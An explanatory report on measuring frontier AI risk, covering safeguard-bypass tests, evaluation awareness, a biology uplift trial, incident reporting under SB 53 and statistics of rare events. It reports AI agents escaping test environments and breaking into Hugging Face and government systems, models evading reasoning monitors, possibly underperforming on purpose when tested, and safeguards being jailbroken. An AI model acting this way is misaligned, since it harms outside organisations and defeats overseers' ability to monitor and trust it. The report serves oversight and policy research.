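GAO's test is strong evidence that the safeguards on leading products could be bypassed in spring 2026. It is weaker evidence about marginal risk, because no comparison group of equally capable investigators spent 12 hours trying to write the same plans with a search engine. Experts also had to decide which parts of the plans GAO could check safely, so the test does not show that a real attacker could have carried any of them out.

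A bombing of this kind, like a blackout caused by human hackers, would seem to fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophe, even if it killed 60 people, because ordinary explosives are not among the weapons the law names.

A test can also measure how often safeguards fail. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), by AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

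Companies have since replaced those models, but the comparison still helps interpret GAO's result. An 8% failure rate is much better than 94% if each user asks once. But a determined user can rephrase the request and try other techniques, and only one attempt has to work. GAO's staff were that determined, and the safeguards on all four American products eventually failed.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

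Success on a test proves that a model has an ability under the test's conditions. If the model fails, the strength of the evidence that it lacks the ability depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it.

Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it, and that the test would reveal the ability, if present, with probability d. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

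(1 − d) / (2 − d)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and d is the chance that a test would reveal the capability if the model had it. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the capability falls to about 9% when d is 90%, 33% when d is 50%, and 44% when d is 20%. In the last case, the test provides almost no evidence. If the model succeeds, the chance is close to 100% whatever d is. Testers seldom know d, and they have a reason to overestimate it because they designed the test.

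Evaluators can miss an ability by running too few trials. A model that succeeds in one run out of 20 has a 54% chance of failing 12 runs in a row. An attacker who could afford 50 independent runs would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Fifty runs would cost $8,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.

Weak elicitation can also make a test understate what a model can do. Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and training, to bring out a model's full ability. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, ranked 18 models on a hacking test, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, against 80 for Claude Mythos. Booz Allen then gave Sonnet 5 added software, and the result undercut the whole ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. A government that had used the original ranking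 to focus on the top three models would have chosen the wrong ones.

Test results also depend on how much computing a model can use. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview kept improving as it was allowed to process more text, up to the largest amount tested, so the results don't show what it could have done with a larger budget. AISI similarly noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. Refusals can also hide an ability, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that can't answer. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some of its biology tests, which exaggerates the model's ability but gives a safer upper limit.

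A model's failure can go out of date, even if the test was careful. Mythos could not complete Cooling Tower in April, but a later version of the same model could. A failure is also easily mistaken for a limit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the company's "Easy" challenges against real software and hardware, 39% of its "Hard" ones and none of its "Elite" ones. The model then broke into Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs, so its "Elite" score did not show that well-protected targets were beyond it.

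The two tests used different targets, so their results don't contradict each other. The difficulty labels also don't reliably predict what models will be able to do next. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Irregular's Hard challenges (17%) than on its Easy ones (14%), so the challenges people expect to be difficult may not be the most difficult for a model.

A success can also mislead, though in fewer ways. If a test uses known software flaws, the model may have read about them in training. OpenAI was concerned about this when it tested GPT-6 Astra, so it built a new benchmark from flaws discovered in the previous three months. This concern applies less to Zero Energy, because it was new and had no planted route that anyone could have written about.

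### When the model knows it is a test

Models have shown evaluation awareness, the recognition that they are being tested, for some time. In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) described how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it suspected a test and would prefer them to be honest about it. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the technical report OpenAI published with the model in November 2026, recorded more signs of evaluation awareness than before (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*). In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors, which read its written reasoning to look for misbehaviour.

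Test awareness does little to weaken the evidence from a demonstrated success. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have broken into Zero Energy just by recognising that it was in a simulation. At most, this awareness might have made it more likely to keep looking for a way in, because tests usually have a solution.

Failing a test is less reliable evidence than passing it, because a model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could do worse on purpose. Testers can reduce this risk by training the model on similar tasks, which makes an ability harder to hide, or by comparing its score with its performance on related work where it has no reason to hold back. For example, testers should be suspicious if a model writes excellent software but fails a simple test of finding software flaws.

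Evaluation awareness is most damaging to the reliability of tests of how a model chooses to behave. If a model acts well because it thinks someone is watching, its test results are weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere. The system card's finding about monitors makes this problem worse, because reading the model's reasoning is one of the main ways to tell whether it suspects a test.

These results also depend heavily on the situations testers choose. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The AI Security Institute reported on 28 September 2026 that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true, since a model may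 behave better in ordinary office work and worse in a particular kind of hacking task. A review that quoted only one of them would mislead its readers.

### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

Even a perfect test of a model leaves out the person using it. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to understand the model's advice, notice when it is wrong and carry it out by hand. Uplift trials include these steps, and their control groups let researchers measure marginal risk directly.

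Early studies found little effect. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, concluded that the language models it tested did not substantially increase the risk from biological attack planning, because their answers generally mirrored information already on the internet. It also said its tests should be more sensitive. The study dealt with planning, but much of the difficulty of biology lies in laboratory work.

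*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of novices doing such work, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety filters. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with no human guidance.

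The participants worked on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance as completion of the three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, was one of the trial's funders. It was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

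Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

Some other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but among people who attended nearly every session it was larger and statistically significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, though this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones.

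After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This is probably the best single figure from the trial, but it deserves less weight than a result from an analysis chosen in advance.

The participants' behaviour helps to explain why such capable models made so little difference. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The models also often gave wrong answers in one of the core tasks, and novices may not know enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and the AI group's confidence in AI's usefulness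 fell over the weeks.

### How many people a trial needs

The trial's main weakness was that so few people succeeded in either group. When success is rare, chance can easily hide a large effect. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

Here p1 is the success rate without AI and p2 is the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting the effect if it is real.

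Suppose 5% of the control group succeeds and AI doubles this to 10%. The terms in square brackets are 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.05² = 0.0025. Dividing gives 55, and multiplying by 2.8², or 7.84, gives 431.2. The trial needs 432 people in each group, or 864 in all.

| Success rate with AI, if 5% succeed without it | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
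| 7.5% | 1,467 | 2,934 |
| 10% | 432 | 864 |
| 15% | 138 | 276 |
| 25% | 47 | 94 |

If AI doubled the success rate, then with 76 people in each group, about four would succeed without AI and eight with it. That gap of four is only slightly larger than the variation expected from chance, which is about three people. With 432 in each group, about 22 would succeed without AI and 43 with it, and the gap of 21 is nearly three times the variation expected from chance.

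Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for a difference that would be much easier to detect, with 18.8% of participants succeeding without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people in each group would have been enough if those rates had been right.

A large enough trial would be expensive. At 39 four-hour sessions each, 864 people would need about 135,000 hours in the laboratory, compared with about 24,000 in the actual trial. Researchers can get more information from fewer people by measuring more common outcomes, such as how far each person progresses. They can also move the tasks onto a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this with 57 novices, ten of whom had no science background and worked through written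 and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each person can answer many questions, so a small group yields a lot of data. But computer tasks leave out the manual work, where Hong and colleagues' participants had much of their trouble.

### What a null result rules out

A trial of students using 2025 models gives a government little reassurance about what a trained scientist could do with a 2026 model. OpenAI released GPT-5 partway through the trial, and time horizons have since grown from about two hours to about a work week. That growth is weak evidence about pipetting, but it suggests that newer models may be better at the analytical parts of the work, including the task where the older models kept making mistakes.

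The effect of skill is harder to predict. An expert can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why other studies have found large benefits for trained researchers. Biosecurity experts quoted in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* also thought AI could lower the barrier for people with scientific training. But an expert already knows much of what a model could say, so the model might add less risk.

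Even if AI multiplied everyone's chance of success by the same factor, skilled people would gain more in percentage points. With a factor of 1.4, a novice's chance would rise two points, from 5% to 7%, while a virologist's would rise 16 points, from 40% to 56%. Trials of novices can't show what the factor is for virologists, and a trial that asked virologists to attempt something closer to a weapon would itself be dangerous.

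The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways. The participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. The 5% success rate is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a novice could make a virus at home. Because the trial supplied equipment and materials, it also did not test whether AI helps people obtain them, which may be the hardest part for someone working in secret.

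People who think the alarm is exaggerated can fairly say that a weak result counts against the most alarming predictions, though it does not rule out every danger. Before the results came in, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, would complete the core tasks, but only four did. Allowing for chance, the true rate for people like these, with those models and eight weeks in a good laboratory, was probably no higher than about 13%. Anyone who said in mid-2025 that chatbots had already made virology easy for beginners was wrong, and it is fair to ask them to be more cautious about the next generation of models.

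The reply is much weaker against people who were worried about a doubling, because the trial was too small to detect one reliably. It also becomes weaker with each new model. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released better models. A larger trial would take longer. A government that wanted current answers could keep a laboratory, an approved protocol and a recruitment process ready, and run a new round whenever models improved substantially. If each round recruited similar people and included a small internet-only group, researchers could pool those control groups over time, and each new round would need fewer people.

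## Records of incidents and near misses

Laboratory tests mostly reveal problems that testers have thought to look for. Records of AI use outside the laboratory can include problems nobody expected, and they show whether the people affected noticed and coped. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during hacking tests that were supposed to be simulations. The company wrote that its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether the target was real.

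Incidents and near misses are not designed experiments, so records of them lack a comparison group. The company involved also usually holds most of the evidence.

### What California requires developers to report

California's SB 53, which is mainly a transparency law, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES. The text of the law, the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

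- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

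A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the agency has to review only those from developers.

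Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The summaries could give the state its only regular view of models that companies have not released. But each company largely decides how thorough its assessments are. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that requiring companies to report on assessments without setting a minimum standard for them gives companies a reason to assess less rigorously.

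The incident reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot use it to obtain them. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Because only a few companies make frontier models, Cal OES may have to remove a lot of detail so that readers can't guess which company an incident involved.

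### The incidents at AI companies in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps by itself.) About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause is weak evidence of how seriously OpenAI took the break-in, because the company had also found signs that its unreleased model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face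 specifically.

Over the next two months OpenAI acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). On 20 September another agent gained internet access it was not supposed to have. According to its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October.

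The known damage was limited. Agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. The US Securities and Exchange Commission said agents obtained no nonpublic information from it, and the Department of Education found no evidence that they affected its website or databases, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

The companies have records of what their agents did, so there is little doubt that AI caused these incidents. But there is no baseline to compare them with. Until the September escape, every incident OpenAI had disclosed dated from 20 July or earlier, so the stream of announcements in August and September showed that people were searching harder, not that agents were misbehaving more often.

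The number of incidents also depends heavily on how an incident is defined. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. That figure covers any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, including failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents caused no known harm.

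The Hugging Face break-in did not count under California's definition. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told state legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in met every condition of the fourth. The agents arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to make them attack a real company, but it is hard to argue that an incident with no injuries and little financial loss "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

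Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the fourth category is circular. Officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived anyone, or what the event implies about future risk, until they have the details that a report would contain. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws have the same problem.

A Cal OES spokesperson replied to this kind of criticism by saying that the legislature never meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable for an ordinary data breach, but much less convincing for an event that led the developer to stop its agents and rework its security. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it.

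Another gap is that developers must report only incidents involving frontier models. Reporting would be voluntary for the Claude models that appear to fall below the law's computing threshold, however capable those models are. The first annual report could therefore comply with the law and still omit most of what alarmed people in 2026.

### Attack statistics from Britain and Japan

The company incidents involved agents that nobody had told to attack outsiders. Criminals and hostile governments also use AI to cause harm deliberately, and the evidence of this comes mostly from agencies that deal with the victims.

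On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

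The NCSC named the tools, which is better evidence of AI's role than a rise in attacks alone. But the word "marked" does not quantify the increase, and the agency's earlier figures are not a suitable baseline because they do not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* reports that the agency handled 429 incidents in roughly the year to September 2025. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a lecture in which the agency's chief executive said it had dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and had linked about three quarters of them to governments.

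A rise in major attacks does not by itself show that AI is responsible. Major attacks had already risen by 50% in the 2025 figures, and the NCSC attributed the rise mainly to groups backed by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

Japan has a better baseline but weaker evidence about the cause. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. At the spring rate, it would have received about 107 reports at most in 16 days, so more than 700 need another explanation.

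Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a breakdown. Other causes could produce a sudden jump in reports. For example, if attackers break into one company that stores data for 300 others, the regulator may receive 300 reports of one attack. The count would be the same if AI agents had carried out 300 separate attacks. To distinguish the two cases, the regulator would have to investigate a random sample of the breaches and publish how many showed clear signs of AI use.

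Neither set of figures provides much direct evidence about catastrophe. A thousand thefts of customer records may include none that came close to causing a deadly blackout. But the figures are relevant to estimating how often attackers try, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

### How a nuclear regulator calculates near misses

A precursor, or near miss, is a lesser event that completes some of the steps leading to a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied precursors systematically since 1979. Its analysts calculate the chance that an actual reactor incident would have gone on to damage the core.

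The analysts start with a model of the power station where the event happened. The model lists the sequences of failures that could damage the core, with a probability for each failure. The analysts set the probability to 1 for whatever failed in the real event. They leave equipment that worked with its usual chance of failing, because it may have worked that day by luck. They then recalculate the chance of core damage.

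Suppose a storm cuts off a power station's outside electricity, and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The second generator works and nothing else happens. To damage the core, three more things would have had to go wrong: the second generator fails (a 5% chance, say), a steam-driven cooling pump fails (4%), and staff do not restore power in time (10%). The storm and the first generator's failure are already facts, so

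chance of core damage = 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.0002

or 1 in 5,000. The NRC treats an event as a precursor if the chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" one at 1 in 1,000.

To do the calculation, analysts also have to ask why something failed. If the first generator stopped because of contaminated fuel, and both generators draw on the same tank, the second might have had a 50% chance of failing instead of 5%. The chance of core damage would then be 1 in 500, and the event would be significant.

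In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining, though no accident had occurred. For a hidden fault like this, analysts estimate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it existed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the increase at about 6 in 1,000.

Regulators can roughly estimate the accident rate without waiting for an accident by adding up the chances that many precursors would have led to one. If 100 reactors ran for ten years and had 50 precursors, each with an average 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, the chances would add up to 0.005 over 1,000 reactor-years. This is a rate of about five core-damage accidents per million reactor-years.

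### What the same calculation would need for AI

Applying this method to the Hugging Face break-in would mean taking the escape and the attack as given and asking what else would have had to happen for a catastrophe. One possible answer is that the agents would have had to reach a system whose failure could kill dozens of people, nobody would have stopped them in time, and the failure would have been as bad as it could be. Nobody has measured the chances of these three steps. If each is between 1% and 30%, the chance of a catastrophe was between 1 in a million and about 1 in 37. By the NRC's standards, that range runs from barely worth recording to far beyond "significant".

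Engineers could narrow the range for particular targets. An electric utility's staff know which steps lead from its office network to a blackout, and tests on simulated networks like AISI's could show how often some of those steps succeed. But there is no agreed list of steps for most other routes to catastrophe.

AI agents also differ from reactor parts such as pumps because an agent that fails at one step may try a different route to causing harm. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a single route will therefore tend to underestimate the danger. Defenders adapt too, which reduces the danger.

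Even with a complete list of steps, calculating a rate requires a count of exposures, the occasions when the event could have happened. The NRC counts reactor-years. For AI, what to count is much less obvious, and the choice changes the rate enormously. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of test runs, and then widened the search to 481 million, including many unrelated to hacking. AISI found a similar problem in its own hacking tests in July and described it in its *Incident Report*.

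| Search | Runs with unauthorised action | Runs or transcripts searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first search | 6 | 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider search | 7 | 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, all seven models | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |

These rates are all correct, but they measure behaviour under different conditions. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from work in which the model had little opportunity or reason to attack anyone. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. AISI says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions. The most useful denominator for a precursor calculation would be the number of runs in which a capable model had a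 difficult task and a way to reach real systems, but no company publishes that number.

The third requirement is full reporting of events that did no harm. American reactor operators must report specified failures to the NRC, generally within 60 days, even if nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped. Precursor analysis is based on those reports. Three of California's four categories of reportable incident require harm to have occurred, so the state will mostly collect reports of accidents rather than near misses.

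### Incidents that nobody finds or reports

A company can report only the incidents it notices. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Anthropic began searching for incidents after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Its first search missed an incident from January, which it found only in August. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it never starts for incidents that go undiscovered.

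Outsiders also depend on companies to explain what happened. In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation it concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real, and said it should not have made such strong claims so early. The correction is encouraging, but nobody outside the company could have made it without the transcripts.

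OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but with restrictions. Mission Local reports that the researchers could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May, and that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Their findings are therefore much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI.

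Independent searches can reveal roughly how much everyone is missing. Suppose a company finds 40 incidents, outside researchers find 10, and five are on both lists. The company has found half of the outsiders' incidents, which suggests that it has found about half of all of them:

estimated total = 40 × 10 / 5 = 80

Between them they have found 45, so about 35 remain unknown. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It assumes that the two searches are independent, and it underestimates the total if both tend to find the same conspicuous cases. The estimate would still be better than treating the company's 40 as the total. Outsiders would need their own way to detect cases. The research group Transluce has shown that this is possible by identifying attempted intrusions that appeared to come from OpenAI's agents, including one that OpenAI had not confirmed when Condon reported it.

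Someone could object that records this incomplete do more harm than good, because the company that searches hardest for incidents will look the most dangerous and a government could end up punishing honesty. Arnold and Llerena accept that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny, but they see this as a reason to make reporting compulsory for all. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and giving them more time to report incidents that need no emergency response.

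Their case is persuasive, because much of a report's value doesn't depend on complete data. A single well-documented incident proves that something can happen. It can also prompt others to check, as OpenAI's disclosure did at Anthropic, and AISI is now auditing its own past tests. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes producing such evidence as a central purpose of SB 53 and says California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

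Trends in reported incidents are hard to interpret because the share of incidents that a company finds can change. If a company reports 10 incidents one year and 30 the next, the true number may have tripled, or it may have stayed at 40 while the share the company found rose from a quarter to three quarters. A state would have some chance of distinguishing these cases if it asked developers to report how many runs they had searched and how.

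## What can be inferred when no catastrophe has happened

A disaster that kills dozens of people is hard to miss, unlike a break-in, which a company may overlook for months. Nobody has so far attributed such a disaster to a frontier model, so a review can start from a fairly reliable count of zero. But it can infer very little about the annual risk from so few years, and even less because AI models keep changing.

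### What a run of quiet years rules out

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p every year and that what happens in one year has no effect on the next. The chance of a quiet year is 1 − p, so the chance of n quiet years in a row is

(1 − p)^n

Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have given the observed run less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

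upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this upper limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. If none of 300 patients died, the death rate could still be as high as 1%.

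| Quiet years | 95% upper limit on the annual chance | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 298 | 1.0% | 1% |

About three years have passed since the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Three years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only an annual chance above 63%, which hardly anyone believed. Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 298 such years. The record also does little to settle a realistic disagreement. If one official thinks the annual chance is 2% and another thinks it is 1%, three years without a catastrophe had a 94% chance of happening if the first is right and 97% if the second is. Someone who began undecided between them should now favour the lower figure by 51 to 49.

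Treating upper limits as estimates causes errors when several are combined. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this criticism of the rule of three. Suppose a century passes without any of five kinds of disaster. Each kind has an upper limit of 3% a year, and adding them gives 15%. But the century contained no disaster of any of the five kinds, so the limit for all five together is also 3%.

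Testers can run trials much faster than a government can accumulate years of observation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to AI safety tests, including one with 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, which would still allow up to 5,700 harmful answers to a million similar prompts.

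Kaur also found that a clean result becomes less informative as the harm becomes rarer. A clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14, but towards 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

Evaluators can learn more from a test with no failures by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each question would draw a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refused. They took the ten riskiest questions in a test, fitted a line to how the risk rises towards the extreme, and extended the line to a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

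The method assumes that people will ask the same sorts of questions as the testers did, which a determined attacker may not. It also needs a measured probability for each trial, which a year without a catastrophe does not provide. The nearest equivalent is precursor analysis, which estimates how close each incident came to disaster.

### Why the answer depends on the starting belief

The upper limit does not give the chance of a catastrophe next year. To calculate that, an analyst needs a prior, meaning a belief about p before looking at the record. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n quiet years is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 quiet years is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a run of n quiet years continues, which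 is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it ends is therefore

chance of a catastrophe next year = 1 / (n + 2)

After three quiet years this is one in five. Other priors give very different answers:

| Starting belief | Chance next year, before any record | After 3 quiet years | After 30 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values of p equally likely (Laplace) | 50% | 20% | 3.1% |
| More weight on values near 0 and 1 (the Jeffreys prior) | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
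| Laplace's prior plus 98 imaginary quiet years | 1% | 0.97% | 0.77% |

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes Laplace's rule as common in safety work, where a starting chance of 50% is usually cautious. That starting chance has little effect on the estimate once an engineer has tested a sensor thousands of times. But after three years without a catastrophe, the rule gives a 20% chance of one in the next year, and almost all of that figure comes from the starting chance. The estimate also depends on the unit of time. Applying the rule to 1,095 days instead of three years puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at 25%.

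The first two priors in the table are both standard ways of expressing ignorance, yet they give different estimates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that analysts should put everything they know into the prior and be "candid" instead of deliberately cautious. A review of AI risk therefore has to base its prior on other evidence, such as tests and engineers' knowledge of power grids. It should publish that prior along with the final figure, so that readers can see the assumption that most affected the result.

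### When the risk changes every year

These calculations assume that the risk of a catastrophe is the same every year. But the three years without one began with models like GPT-4 and ended with models that can finish tasks hundreds of times as long. The absence of a catastrophe in 2024 is therefore mainly evidence about the models in use that year.

To allow for change, let h be the expected number of catastrophes in a year, which for small risks is almost the same as the probability. The chance of n quiet years is then

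e^−(h1 + h2 + … + hn)

The record therefore limits only the total of the yearly risks, which must be below about 3 at the 95% level. If the risk is constant over three years, each year's h is at most 1, which gives the same 63% as before. If the risk doubles every year, next year's h is larger than those of all the previous years combined (1 + 2 + 4 is 7, and the next is 8), so the upper limit for next year stays above 95% however long the record is. If the risk rises by only 10% a year, 30 years without a catastrophe give a limit of 27% for the next year, compared with 9.5% if the risk is constant.

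The risk could also be falling, since developers improve their safeguards and defenders repair software. In that case, estimates based on past years would overstate the future risk. Years without a catastrophe do not by themselves show whether the risk is rising or falling.

The method works well when the risk has been stable for a long time. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the 200,000 years that modern humans have existed to set an upper limit on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. The rule of three would put that limit at about 1 in 67,000. The paper uses different cut-offs and concludes that the annual risk is likely below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

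Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that their limits on extinction risk hold only for risks that have stayed constant or declined, and do not cover new technologies. Their example is nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Even if just one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes combined.

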